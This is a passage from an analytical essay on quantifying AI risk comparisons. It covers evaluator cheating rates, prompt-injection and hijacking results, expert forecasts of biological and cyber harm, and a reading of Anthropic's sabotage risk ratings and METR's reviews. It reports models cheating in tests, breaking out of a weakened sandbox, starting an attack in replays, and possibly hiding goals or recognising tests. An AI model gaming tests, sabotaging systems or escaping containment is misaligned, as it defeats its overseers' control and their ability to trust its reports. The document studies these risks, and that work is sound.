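A later CAISI assessment is a counterexample to the broad version of Lutnick's claim. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, "probably more robust" against agent hijacking than other open-weight models. No publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it. "Probably" describes the strength of the evidence and leaves open how much more robust the model is. Interpreting the absence of successful attacks also requires knowing the number of attempts. After 30 independent failures, the true success rate could still be about 10%, compared with about 0.1% after 3,000.

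Scores from different evaluators are harder to compare than scores from one. In another evaluation, CAISI warned that its results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It said this was probably because of differences in the instructions given to the model, the software around it and the amount of text it could process. The same differences could affect safety scores, so comparing CAISI's figure for one model with a developer's figure for another could mislead readers.

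### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's safety tracker compares many developers' models on the same tests. Most public data on AI safety comes from developers' own testing, but Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which develops some of the models tested. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on one of the main tests, so there's no sign that the partnership protected it.

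The cheating rates come from 25 scenarios. One scenario is 4% of 25, so Gray Swan must have run at least some scenarios several times to get GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is 4.1%. If all the scenarios count equally, a single scenario in which Fable nearly always cheats and Astra never does could account for the whole gap. Repeating the same 25 scenarios would make the rates more precise without showing whether the gap holds in other scenarios. The gap between Astra and Grok 4.7, which had a rate of 50.9%, is much more likely to hold, because Grok must have cheated in at least 13 of the scenarios.

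For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, the tracker gives another kind of rate, the share of cases in which at least one of up to 15 attacks succeeded. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 2.3% and Nemotron scored 94.3%, a ratio of 41. If the attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance per attack would be about 0.16% for Argon and 17% for Nemotron, a ratio of about 110. Fakti.bg reported the same results as attack success rates without giving the number of attacks, so its readers couldn't tell whether the ratio was for a single attack or for up to 15.

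Cheating rates from different tests are not comparable. Thirteen models on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* had rates between 0% and 13.9%, while the best model on CheatBench cheated 11% of the time. A rate of 12% would be among the worst results on the first test and among the best on the second. The tests cover different models and also define and detect cheating differently. The UK AI Security Institute counts as cheating any action that goes outside a test's permitted scope or that the rules explicitly forbid. Its automated monitor may miss some cases, so the institute treats its results as lower bounds. NIST similarly warns that its cheating figures show what its current detection tool found and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

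The tracker supports a claim such as "in these 25 scenarios, Grok 4.7 cheated far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra". A company choosing a model for similar unsupervised work could reasonably prefer Astra on that evidence.

### From a test rate to harm

A test rate is one factor in the risk of harm. Others include how many people attempt something harmful, who has access to the model, what safeguards it has, how often attempts succeed and how much damage a successful attempt does. In this table, the 8% and 94% are CAISI's figures for answering malicious requests, and everything else is invented.

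| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests a year | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Share the model answers | 8% | 94% |
| Share of those answers that get past separate filters | 10% | 100% |
| Harmful answers that reach users | 8,000 | 47,000 |
| Share that lead to a successful attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Successful attacks a year | 8 | 9.4 |
| Average loss per attack | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
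| Expected harm a year | $8 million | $5.6 million |

Q answers malicious requests about 12 times as often as P but causes less expected harm, because fewer attackers use it and its help is less effective. If attackers sent Q as many requests as they send P, its expected harm would rise to about $113 million, 14 times P's, with no change in either system's test rate.

Access and safeguards can differ even between two versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Testing the model without filters would give both versions the same score, although the risk from many people using the filtered version could be quite different from the risk from a few approved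 organisations using the one with weaker filters.

Exposure matters for accidents as well as attacks. After the July incident, Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point with the safeguards for general release switched off. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Those rates apply only once a model is in that situation, and don't measure how often it gets into one.

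The weakened sandbox was also designed to make misbehaviour likely. Mythos 5.1 broke out in 21% of those scenarios, but Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored from the same model. The two figures cover different actions and use different units, so their ratio is meaningless. Even so, 21% would be far too high an estimate of the rate in ordinary work.

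The harm from cheating can grow while the rate of cheating in tests stays the same. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute has warned this could happen as models become more capable, because they could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. For example, if a developer's old and new models both cheat in 10% of tests, but cheating by the new one does three times as much damage on average (invented figures), the expected harm per task triples.

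## Turning a comparison into a range of numbers

When a speaker says only that one AI system is more dangerous than another, a listener can still estimate how much risk the more dangerous one adds. The method has seven steps.

1. Name the harm, the conditions of use and the period.
2. Set a low and a high value for the baseline, which here is the reference model's risk.
3. Ask the speaker for a low and a high value of the risk ratio, and what evidence would change them.
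4. If the speaker can't or won't answer, start with a prior for the ratio and update it on the claim.
5. Multiply the baseline by the ratio to get the other model's risk.
6. Subtract the baseline and report the risk difference as a range.
7. Check whether any decision changes within that range.

### From a claim to a ratio

The first step is to identify the harm, because a ratio for one harm may be wrong for another. A speaker might think system B is five times as likely as system A to help someone black out a city but no more likely to help with fraud.

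An assessor estimates the baseline before the ratio. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first estimate how much harm attackers would do without AI, mostly from historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and only then ask experts how much AI adds. An assessor who can't give a precise baseline can choose an order of magnitude, such as "between 0.01% and 0.1% a year".

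For each quantity, Murray and colleagues ask an expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies in that range. The question about confidence is easy to forget, but the answer can change the result a lot. Suppose a speaker puts the ratio between 1.2 and 5 and is 70% confident in that range. If the speaker's beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range is about 0.8 to 7.6, and the speaker thinks there is roughly a 10% chance that B is the safer model.

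A listener can learn what to investigate by asking what would change the ratio. A speaker might say the ratio is near 1.2 if B still needs a skilled human to direct the attack, and near 5 if it doesn't. The listener can then look for tests of how well B works alone.

If the speaker is unavailable, the listener can use the update from the discussion of bare orderings, in which s measures how far apart the two risks might be. With a baseline of 0.1% a year, the claim that B is more dangerous implies these 90% ranges for the added risk:

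| s | Type of comparison | Risk that B adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Two near-identical versions | 0.0015 to 0.06 percentage points |
| 0.5 | Two fairly similar models | 0.008 to 0.85 percentage points |
| 1 | Two very different models | 0.016 to 9 percentage points |

These ranges assume that the claim is reliable and that the listener already knows A's risk. The last range is so wide that asking the speaker a single question is probably worthwhile.

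### Models A and B

The harm in this example is again an AI-assisted blackout of a large city that lasts more than a day, within one year, with the models' misuse filters on. All the figures are invented. If A's risk is 0.1% a year and B's is 1.2 to 5 times as high, B's risk is 0.12% to 0.5% a year. That is 0.02 to 0.4 percentage points higher than A's, or one extra blackout every 250 to 5,000 years on average.

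If the company knows only that A's risk is between 0.01% and 1%, the added risk is between 0.002 and 4 percentage points. Uncertainty about the ratio accounts for a factor of 20 in that range, because a ratio of 1.2 adds 0.2 times A's risk and a ratio of 5 adds 4 times. Uncertainty about A's risk accounts for a larger factor of 100.

We can test whether this affects a decision with the earlier figures of $10 billion for a blackout and an extra $20 million a year in savings for B's customers.

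| A's annual risk | Risk that B adds | Extra expected harm a year | Break-even ratio | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.002 to 0.04 points | $0.2 million to $4 million | 21 | B |
| 0.1% | 0.02 to 0.4 points | $2 million to $40 million | 3 | Depends on the ratio |
| 1% | 0.2 to 4 points | $20 million to $400 million | 1.2 | A |

A better estimate of the ratio helps only in the middle row. In each of the other two rows, every ratio between 1.2 and 5 leads to the same choice, apart from a tie at exactly 1.2 in the bottom row. The company should therefore investigate A's risk before it argues about how much worse B is.

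Checking B against a limit on total risk requires B's own risk, not the difference between A's risk and B's. In the middle row, B's risk is 0.12% to 0.5%, so B would meet a limit of 1% a year whatever the ratio, but it might exceed a limit of 0.3%.

Multiplying the two lowest values and then the two highest gives a range that is too wide, because the two quantities are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. If 0.01% to 1% and 1.2 to 5 are both 90% ranges, and the quantities are independent and each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the added risk is about 0.006 to 1.7 percentage points, with a median of 0.13. The average is higher, about 0.45, because there is a small chance that the added risk is very large. B breaks even at 0.2 percentage points. The median is below that, so B is probably the better choice, but the average is above it, so B's expected losses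 exceed its expected gains.

The company could report that, over the next year, B would add between 0.006 and 1.7 percentage points to the chance of an AI-assisted blackout, compared with A. It could add that most of the uncertainty comes from A's risk, which could be ten times higher or lower than the central estimate of 0.1%.

### When nobody can defend a baseline

Sometimes even a hundredfold range for the baseline would be a guess. One reason, according to *Dark Speculation* (2025), is that analysts have neither observed nor anticipated many of the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, so they have no full list of events to assign probabilities to. The paper proposes that some people write detailed scenarios while others independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each, as insurance underwriters do.

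The risk of losing human control over an AI system is zero in a world without AI, so an assessor can't express it as a ratio to that baseline. The assessor can instead use an earlier model as the reference or estimate the added risk directly.

An assessor who has a ratio but no baseline should report the ratio and say that the baseline is missing. For Models A and B, the assessor might write, "B is between 1.2 and 5 times as likely as A to help cause a day-long blackout of a large city in the next year. We have no defensible estimate of A's risk, so we can't say how much risk B adds or whether either model meets a given limit."

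The assessor can also report the baselines at which the decision would change. With the costs in the example, B is better if A's risk is below 0.05% a year, and A is better if it is above 1%. Between those levels, the choice depends on the ratio. Someone who can't estimate A's risk may still have good reason to think it is below 0.05%.

If the speaker can't defend a ratio either, the report should say which system is claimed to be more dangerous and that the size of the difference is unknown. A regulator may still have to act on that ranking. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts convened at Oxford, recommends numerical estimates wherever possible. Where they aren't possible, regulators and companies would agree on a set of harmful scenarios and assign tiers by how much of a scenario has come true. If that fails too, they would sort models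 by capability. This order is sensible because a scenario at least describes the harm, while a capability may never lead to one.

### Rankings of three or more systems

Decision analysts have a standard way to turn a ranking into numbers, called rank-order centroid weights. In a ranking of n items, the item in position k gets the weight

w_k = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

For three items, the top weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 0.611, and the others are 0.278 and 0.111. The weights add up to 1, so they are shares of a total, which has to come from another source. If three models together cause $18 million of expected harm a year (an invented figure), the method assigns $11 million to the most dangerous, $5 million to the next and $2 million to the least dangerous.

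The method assumes that every set of shares that fits the ranking is equally likely, and the weights are the average of all those sets. This is useful when an analyst knows only the order, but it also introduces an assumption about how far apart the items are. For two models the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the method treats "more dangerous" as "three times as dangerous". A listener with an s of 0.8 would conclude roughly the same.

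The implied ratio also depends on how many models are in the list. The most dangerous model gets 3 times the weight of the next one in a list of two, 2.2 times in a list of three and 1.5 times in a list of ten. Adding seven safe models to a list of three doesn't change how dangerous the top two are, so the drop in their ratio from 2.2 to 1.5 is an artefact of the method.

The weights can be far from test results. They would give shares of 61%, 28% and 11% in both of the following cases. Gray Swan's cheating rates for Grok 4.7, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra give 91%, 7% and 1%, while the UK AI Security Institute's rates for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 give 37%, 33% and 30%. An analyst who has any idea how much the models differ should use that instead of the weights.

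### Risk thresholds

In the last step, the assessor checks the result against a risk threshold. The threshold can't replace the baseline, because it is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, not an estimate of how much there is.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed that AI companies set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Three companies had by then published policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model that trigger extra safeguards, but none appeared to have a clear limit on harm. Such a limit might be "the chance that cybercriminals use this system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points". Companies would use these limits to help decide which capabilities were too dangerous, then rely mainly on capability tests, because estimates of AI risk were still unreliable.

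Limits in common units would let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, and a limit set in advance is harder to loosen when a product is ready for sale. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company with a risk threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates. They note that many industries use two limits. British nuclear regulation, for instance, sets limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 per plant-year. A risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable, and an operator must reduce a risk between the two as far as is reasonably practicable. Two limits work well with a range of estimates, since a model whose whole range falls between them needs more safeguards but not a ban.

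Most of what followed was still about capabilities. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, and companies have since published safety frameworks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes their thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Its example is "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which cannot be enforced consistently without numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers measure marginal risk against different baselines.

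*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes replacing the companies' differing thresholds for misuse with limits on expected harm. For each kind of misuse, analysts would separate the harm that attackers would do without AI from the harm that AI adds. But the paper concludes that the evidence on biological weapons is too limited to support a number.

### Surveys of experts

Forecasting surveys can supply both a baseline and a ratio. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then to revise their estimates under various assumptions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the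 results. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Assumption | Annual risk | Ratio to baseline | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | | |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 5 | 1.2 points |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 | 0.95 points |
| The same, but with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 1.3 | 0.1 points |

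Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts' answers were consistent, their estimate for 2028 should have moved towards 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that the fivefold rise may have been too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. AI had already passed the test, but the median answer was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the groups were different.

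In this later survey, a quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold gap. An AI model that doubled the risk would add 0.005 percentage points by the lower estimate and 1 percentage point by the higher one.

Parry and colleagues also tested how well their forecasters could predict an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. About 6.6% of those with only the internet completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models from the summer of 2025. The median forecasts had been 12% and 27%, respectively. About five people succeeded in the first group and four in the second, so chance could easily explain the difference. By a standard calculation, the true ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet-only group's could be anywhere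 from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI doubled the success rate.

After learning the result, the participants who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a future laboratory trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That fivefold difference raised the median estimate only from 0.3% to 0.7%. So a model described as "five times better at biology" isn't necessarily five times as dangerous.

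Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% if governments and organisations added no new precautions and 12% if they took cost-effective ones, a ratio of about 0.6. A constant risk of about 4.6% a year gives a 21% chance over five years.

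That is far above the 0.3% a year for an epidemic, partly because it covers more kinds of attack and counts financial losses. It also covers all AI systems, so using it as the baseline for Model A requires an estimate of A's share. Saeri and colleagues stress that their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5% describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, and the true risk could easily lie outside it. They also note that forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people. Much of the difference between published estimates may therefore come from different definitions of the harm.

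### Models that link test scores to harm

Analysts can also build a baseline from smaller estimates. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the chance that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The calculation uses six quantities: how many people have relevant training, what share could make a virus, what share would be caught or stopped, what share would try, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

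Righetti estimates the baseline at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. In the scenario with more capable AI, an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates can make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also helps plan attacks. The risk is then 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Four of the six quantities are the same in both scenarios, so a world with a high baseline also has a high risk with AI. The overlap between the two ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

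Eleven reviewers gave their own estimates, and the median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, a sixfold increase, compared with about sevenfold for Righetti. The estimates of added deaths differed more. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and the reviewers' from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, which is the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework as Righetti reads it. At the same value per death, the reviewers' 6,000 extra deaths come to about $50 billion, which is below that level.

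*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates and installs malware at a large company. Forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and asked how likely the group was to succeed if each task was the hardest one its AI model could solve. The experts' answers were 30% to 35% for the models of the time, which is 1.2 to 1.4 times the chance without AI. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they were 40% to 65%, or 1.6 to 2.6 times the chance without AI. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers dropped the answers of two who had misunderstood what was being asked.

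SaferAI's full method multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Moderate increases in each can produce a large increase in risk. In an invented example, if a new model brings in 1.5 times as many attackers, doubles their attempts, makes success 1.4 times as likely and raises the damage by 20%, the risk is about 5 times as high.

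Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of attack. In seven of them, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected harm above the level without AI. Nine human experts made estimates for one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies, and AI models acting as experts made estimates for all nine kinds. The human estimates of the increase in risk were much larger than the models' estimates, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The human experts disagreed with one another much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success. One gave a figure a third of the baseline the researchers had supplied, which suggests that the expert had overlooked the baseline.

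The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they argue for publishing them because other people can check a number. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in annual damage and recorded damage doesn't change, somebody has to revise the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. The method probably underestimates risks in which a few rare attacks do most of the damage, because its ranges describe uncertainty about average harm.

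### Detailed models or direct questions

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that so much detail improves the estimates. Roger would show experts the AI model and its capabilities, then ask them directly for the annual risk and their reasons. Multiplying narrow estimates leaves out effects that could each change the total enormously. For example, criminals might flock to a kind of attack that had become very profitable, and companies might improve their defences as losses mounted. Roger also argues that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and that a risk model chosen by the organisers would hide this disagreement.

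The SaferAI researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. A broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario, so their answers may differ even if they would agree about any one scenario. A detailed model also shows which factors contribute most to the risk, which helps a company decide where to put its safeguards. They conceded that they may lose this advantage when they combine the parts, and that their models don't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. They had not yet compared the two approaches, but hoped to use direct estimates to calibrate the detailed models.

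Roger's objection applies to ratios as well as totals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers succeed 2% of the time with Model A and 3% with Model B. If nothing else differs, the ratio of successful attacks is 1.5. But if the higher success rate makes the attack profitable enough to triple the number of attackers, the ratio is 4.5. An effect cancels out of the ratio only if it changes both models' risks in the same proportion.

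A direct question may capture such effects, and a detailed model lets an assessor see why two answers differ. If the assessor has time for both and gets 1.5 from the detailed model and 4.5 from the direct question, these can be the low and high values of the ratio.

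## A worked reading: Anthropic's risk ratings from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has rated the risk of its own models acting harmfully at least five times since October 2025, each time in words.

| Date | Main models | Harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe | Very low, but not fully negligible |
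| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage, defined in much the same way | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Misaligned actions that contribute to later "significantly harmful outcomes" | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings | Low |

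The October rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published as practice for reports its policy might later require. The February rating comes from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with those systems, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might alter the results of safety research.

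### What the words fix

Anthropic names the models and the harm in its ratings, but gives no probability, time period or size for any change. It attached no number to "very low" in its February tables or its April update, and it also graded the main claims of its August argument in words.

Anthropic's one relevant figure, the 50% rise in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, describes how much damage sabotage could do, not how likely sabotage is. In February Anthropic added that a 50% increase would make the expected harm about half as big as that of the catastrophes themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, that sabotage would raise it to 15%, and that the chance of such sabotage is 1%. Sabotage then adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. "Very low" could describe either the 1% or the 0.05 points, which differ by a factor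 of 20. In February Anthropic applied the words to the risk of "catastrophic sabotage", and in April to the risk of harmful outcomes that the model's actions enable, so what it rated may also have changed.

Anthropic's definition of the risk changed between the two assessments. The February assessment of Opus 4.6 covered catastrophes, while the April one covered "significantly harmful" outcomes, which sounds like a wider category. A wider category would raise the risk even for an identical model. Other changes narrowed the definition. In April Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes", although in February it had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. It also cut the list of pathways from eight to six, dropping sabotage inside other AI developers and inside governments, because only a small group of outside customers had access to Mythos Preview. "Higher than for previous models"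 therefore compares risks that are defined somewhat differently, and Anthropic did not restate the older models' risk under the April definition.

Another edit replaced an absolute phrase with a comparative one. Both assessments cover a world in which companies routinely let AI models do significant technical work with very little human oversight. In February Anthropic called serious harm in that world "highly plausible", but in April it wrote only that the impact of concern "would be higher".

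The word "low" causes a further difficulty, because Anthropic also uses it as a general term. In February it gave four ratings:

| Risk | February 2026 rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

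It then summed up all four as "risks are low". A reader of only that summary would see no change when the sabotage rating rose to "low" in August. It is also unclear whether "very low" for automated research means a smaller risk than "very low but not negligible" or Anthropic just left off the qualifier.

If each label covers a separate band of risk, we can order eight of the ten possible pairs of ratings in the first table. The April rating is higher than the two before it, and the August and November ratings are higher than all three. The order of the first two ratings and the order of the last two are unknown, as is the size of every gap.

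### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

Anthropic's split between harmful attempts and their success explains how Mythos Preview could be both the best-aligned Claude model and the riskiest. Over a year, the total also depends on how much people use the model:

harmful successes a year = tasks a year × attempts per task × successes per attempt

All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
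|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3 times |
| Harmful attempts per task | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | half |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 4% | 4 times |
| Harmful successes a year | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 times |

The newer model misbehaves half as often per task but is six times as dangerous over the year. If each successful act of misbehavior also did twice as much damage, the expected harm would be 12 times the older model's.

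Anthropic gave evidence on all three factors, though it didn't all point the same way. On attempts, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by essentially all available measures", but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning. Anthropic also gave less weight than before to the good record of earlier models, because ability rose more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases.

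The model was better at getting around restrictions, which raised its chance of success. Anthropic's monitoring had also improved, although the company had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Staff gave the model longer and more independent work than any earlier model, but access outside the company was much narrower than for Opus 4.6.

Concluding that the risk is "higher" requires judging the sizes of these changes as well as their directions. If attempts halved, success rose by 50% and use rose by 20%, the risk would fall by a tenth. Anthropic must have had at least a rough view of how far each factor had moved. Publishing that view, even as "use has roughly tripled", would have given readers far more information than the overall rating did.

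The formula also assumes that attempts are no more common when they are likely to work. A model with hidden goals might wait for a good opportunity. If the newer model in the table made its 30 attempts a year only when the chance of success was 40%, it would succeed 12 times a year instead of 1.2. Anthropic considered this possibility and tested whether the model could deliberately act only very rarely. Anthropic also thought that models up to the level of Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to behave this way without earlier failures revealing it.

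The first factor depends on how well Anthropic's tests would catch a badly misaligned model, and Anthropic argued that they probably would catch one. A post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, questions how reliable the assessment is and suggests that the case for releasing a model at this level rests largely on prior expectations. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance before any tests that a model has dangerous hidden goals. If the tests would catch such a model 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.2%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 0.8%. The remaining risk is four times higher with the less reliable tests, but most of the reassurance in both cases comes from the low starting estimate.

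Anthropic compared its model to a seasoned mountain guide, who can lead clients into more danger than a novice because the climbs are harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that climbers choose their guide, and likens the public to passengers on a plane whose engine is the AI. This objection is about who bears the risk. It doesn't change the risk calculation, but it does affect how much risk is acceptable, since people usually tolerate more risk from activities they have chosen.

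### From "very low" to "low"

Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic raised the rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. But Anthropic also wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", which suggests that it had become less sure of the risk, rather than that it had found the models clearly exceeded some risk threshold.

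Greater uncertainty is a legitimate reason to raise a rating, because it can raise the expected risk even when the central estimate stays the same. Suppose that an assessor's central estimate is 0.05% a year and that "very low" ends at 0.1% (both figures are invented). If the assessor is about two-thirds confident that the true figure is within a factor of 2 of the estimate, the average over all the possibilities is about 0.06%. If the assessor is equally confident only that it is within a factor of 5, the average is about 0.18%, which is above the "very low" range, because the high values raise the average much more than the low values lower it.

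The August rating therefore does not by itself show that Mythos 5 misbehaves more than Mythos Preview, because it combines evidence about the models from the incidents with Anthropic's doubts about its own methods. Those doubts also appear in other assessments. In April, Anthropic held its conclusion about automated research "with less confidence than for any prior model". In June, it decided that Mythos 5 had not reached Anthropic's threshold for help with novel biological weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. In August, according to Axios, it said that its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements in its models' abilities.

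The August report breaks the argument into numbered claims, so readers can see where the words come from. One claim is that a dangerous misalignment that shows up across many situations, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence:

- its experience with earlier models, which makes such misalignment "unlikely";
- its experience with training processes that were adversarial by design, "somewhat unlikely";
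- the way it trained these particular models, "somewhat unlikely";
- its alignment assessment, "unlikely".

The total probability depends on how much the four lines of evidence overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each figure is the probability someone starting at even odds would reach from that evidence alone. The four combine to about 1% if they are independent, but the total stays near 20% if they all reflect the same underlying facts. Some overlap is likely because the earlier record and the alignment assessment both depend on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour, so 1% would be too low on these figures.

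According to Help Net Security, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low again in November. Mythos 5.2 broke out of the weakened sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, but it also voiced more suspicion of being tested. The label would be the same whether the risk had decreased within the "low" band or stayed where it was.

### Outside reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed these assessments since the pilot. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) again accepted the rating when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 report the following March, but thought the alignment assessment might be less sensitive than Anthropic believed, because the model may have recognised some tests. METR also knew of minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected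 it had missed more.

METR's sharpest criticism concerned a different February rating, the "very low" for automated research. That rating covers the risk that AI could speed up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power or gives misaligned systems new ways to do harm. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about what the model could do, which METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are poorly calibrated when they answer such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

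The sample size probably matters more than the miscount. In an invented example, if 20 people answer a survey and none of them thinks the model can do a researcher's job, up to about 14% of all staff could still think so. If only 19 of them had answered, that limit would rise only to about 15%.

METR also objected to the structure of the argument. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research, but AI could speed research up substantially, and so add to the risk, long before it replaced the researchers. An updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took account of Anthropic's planned changes and still found the support inadequate.

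Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low, because by May it had its own test results for Opus 4.6 and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. A reader who saw only METR's agreement would miss that the published reasons did not justify the rating, while one who saw only the criticism might think METR considered the model dangerous. As with the cancer agency's classes, the strength of the evidence has to be judged separately from the size of the risk.

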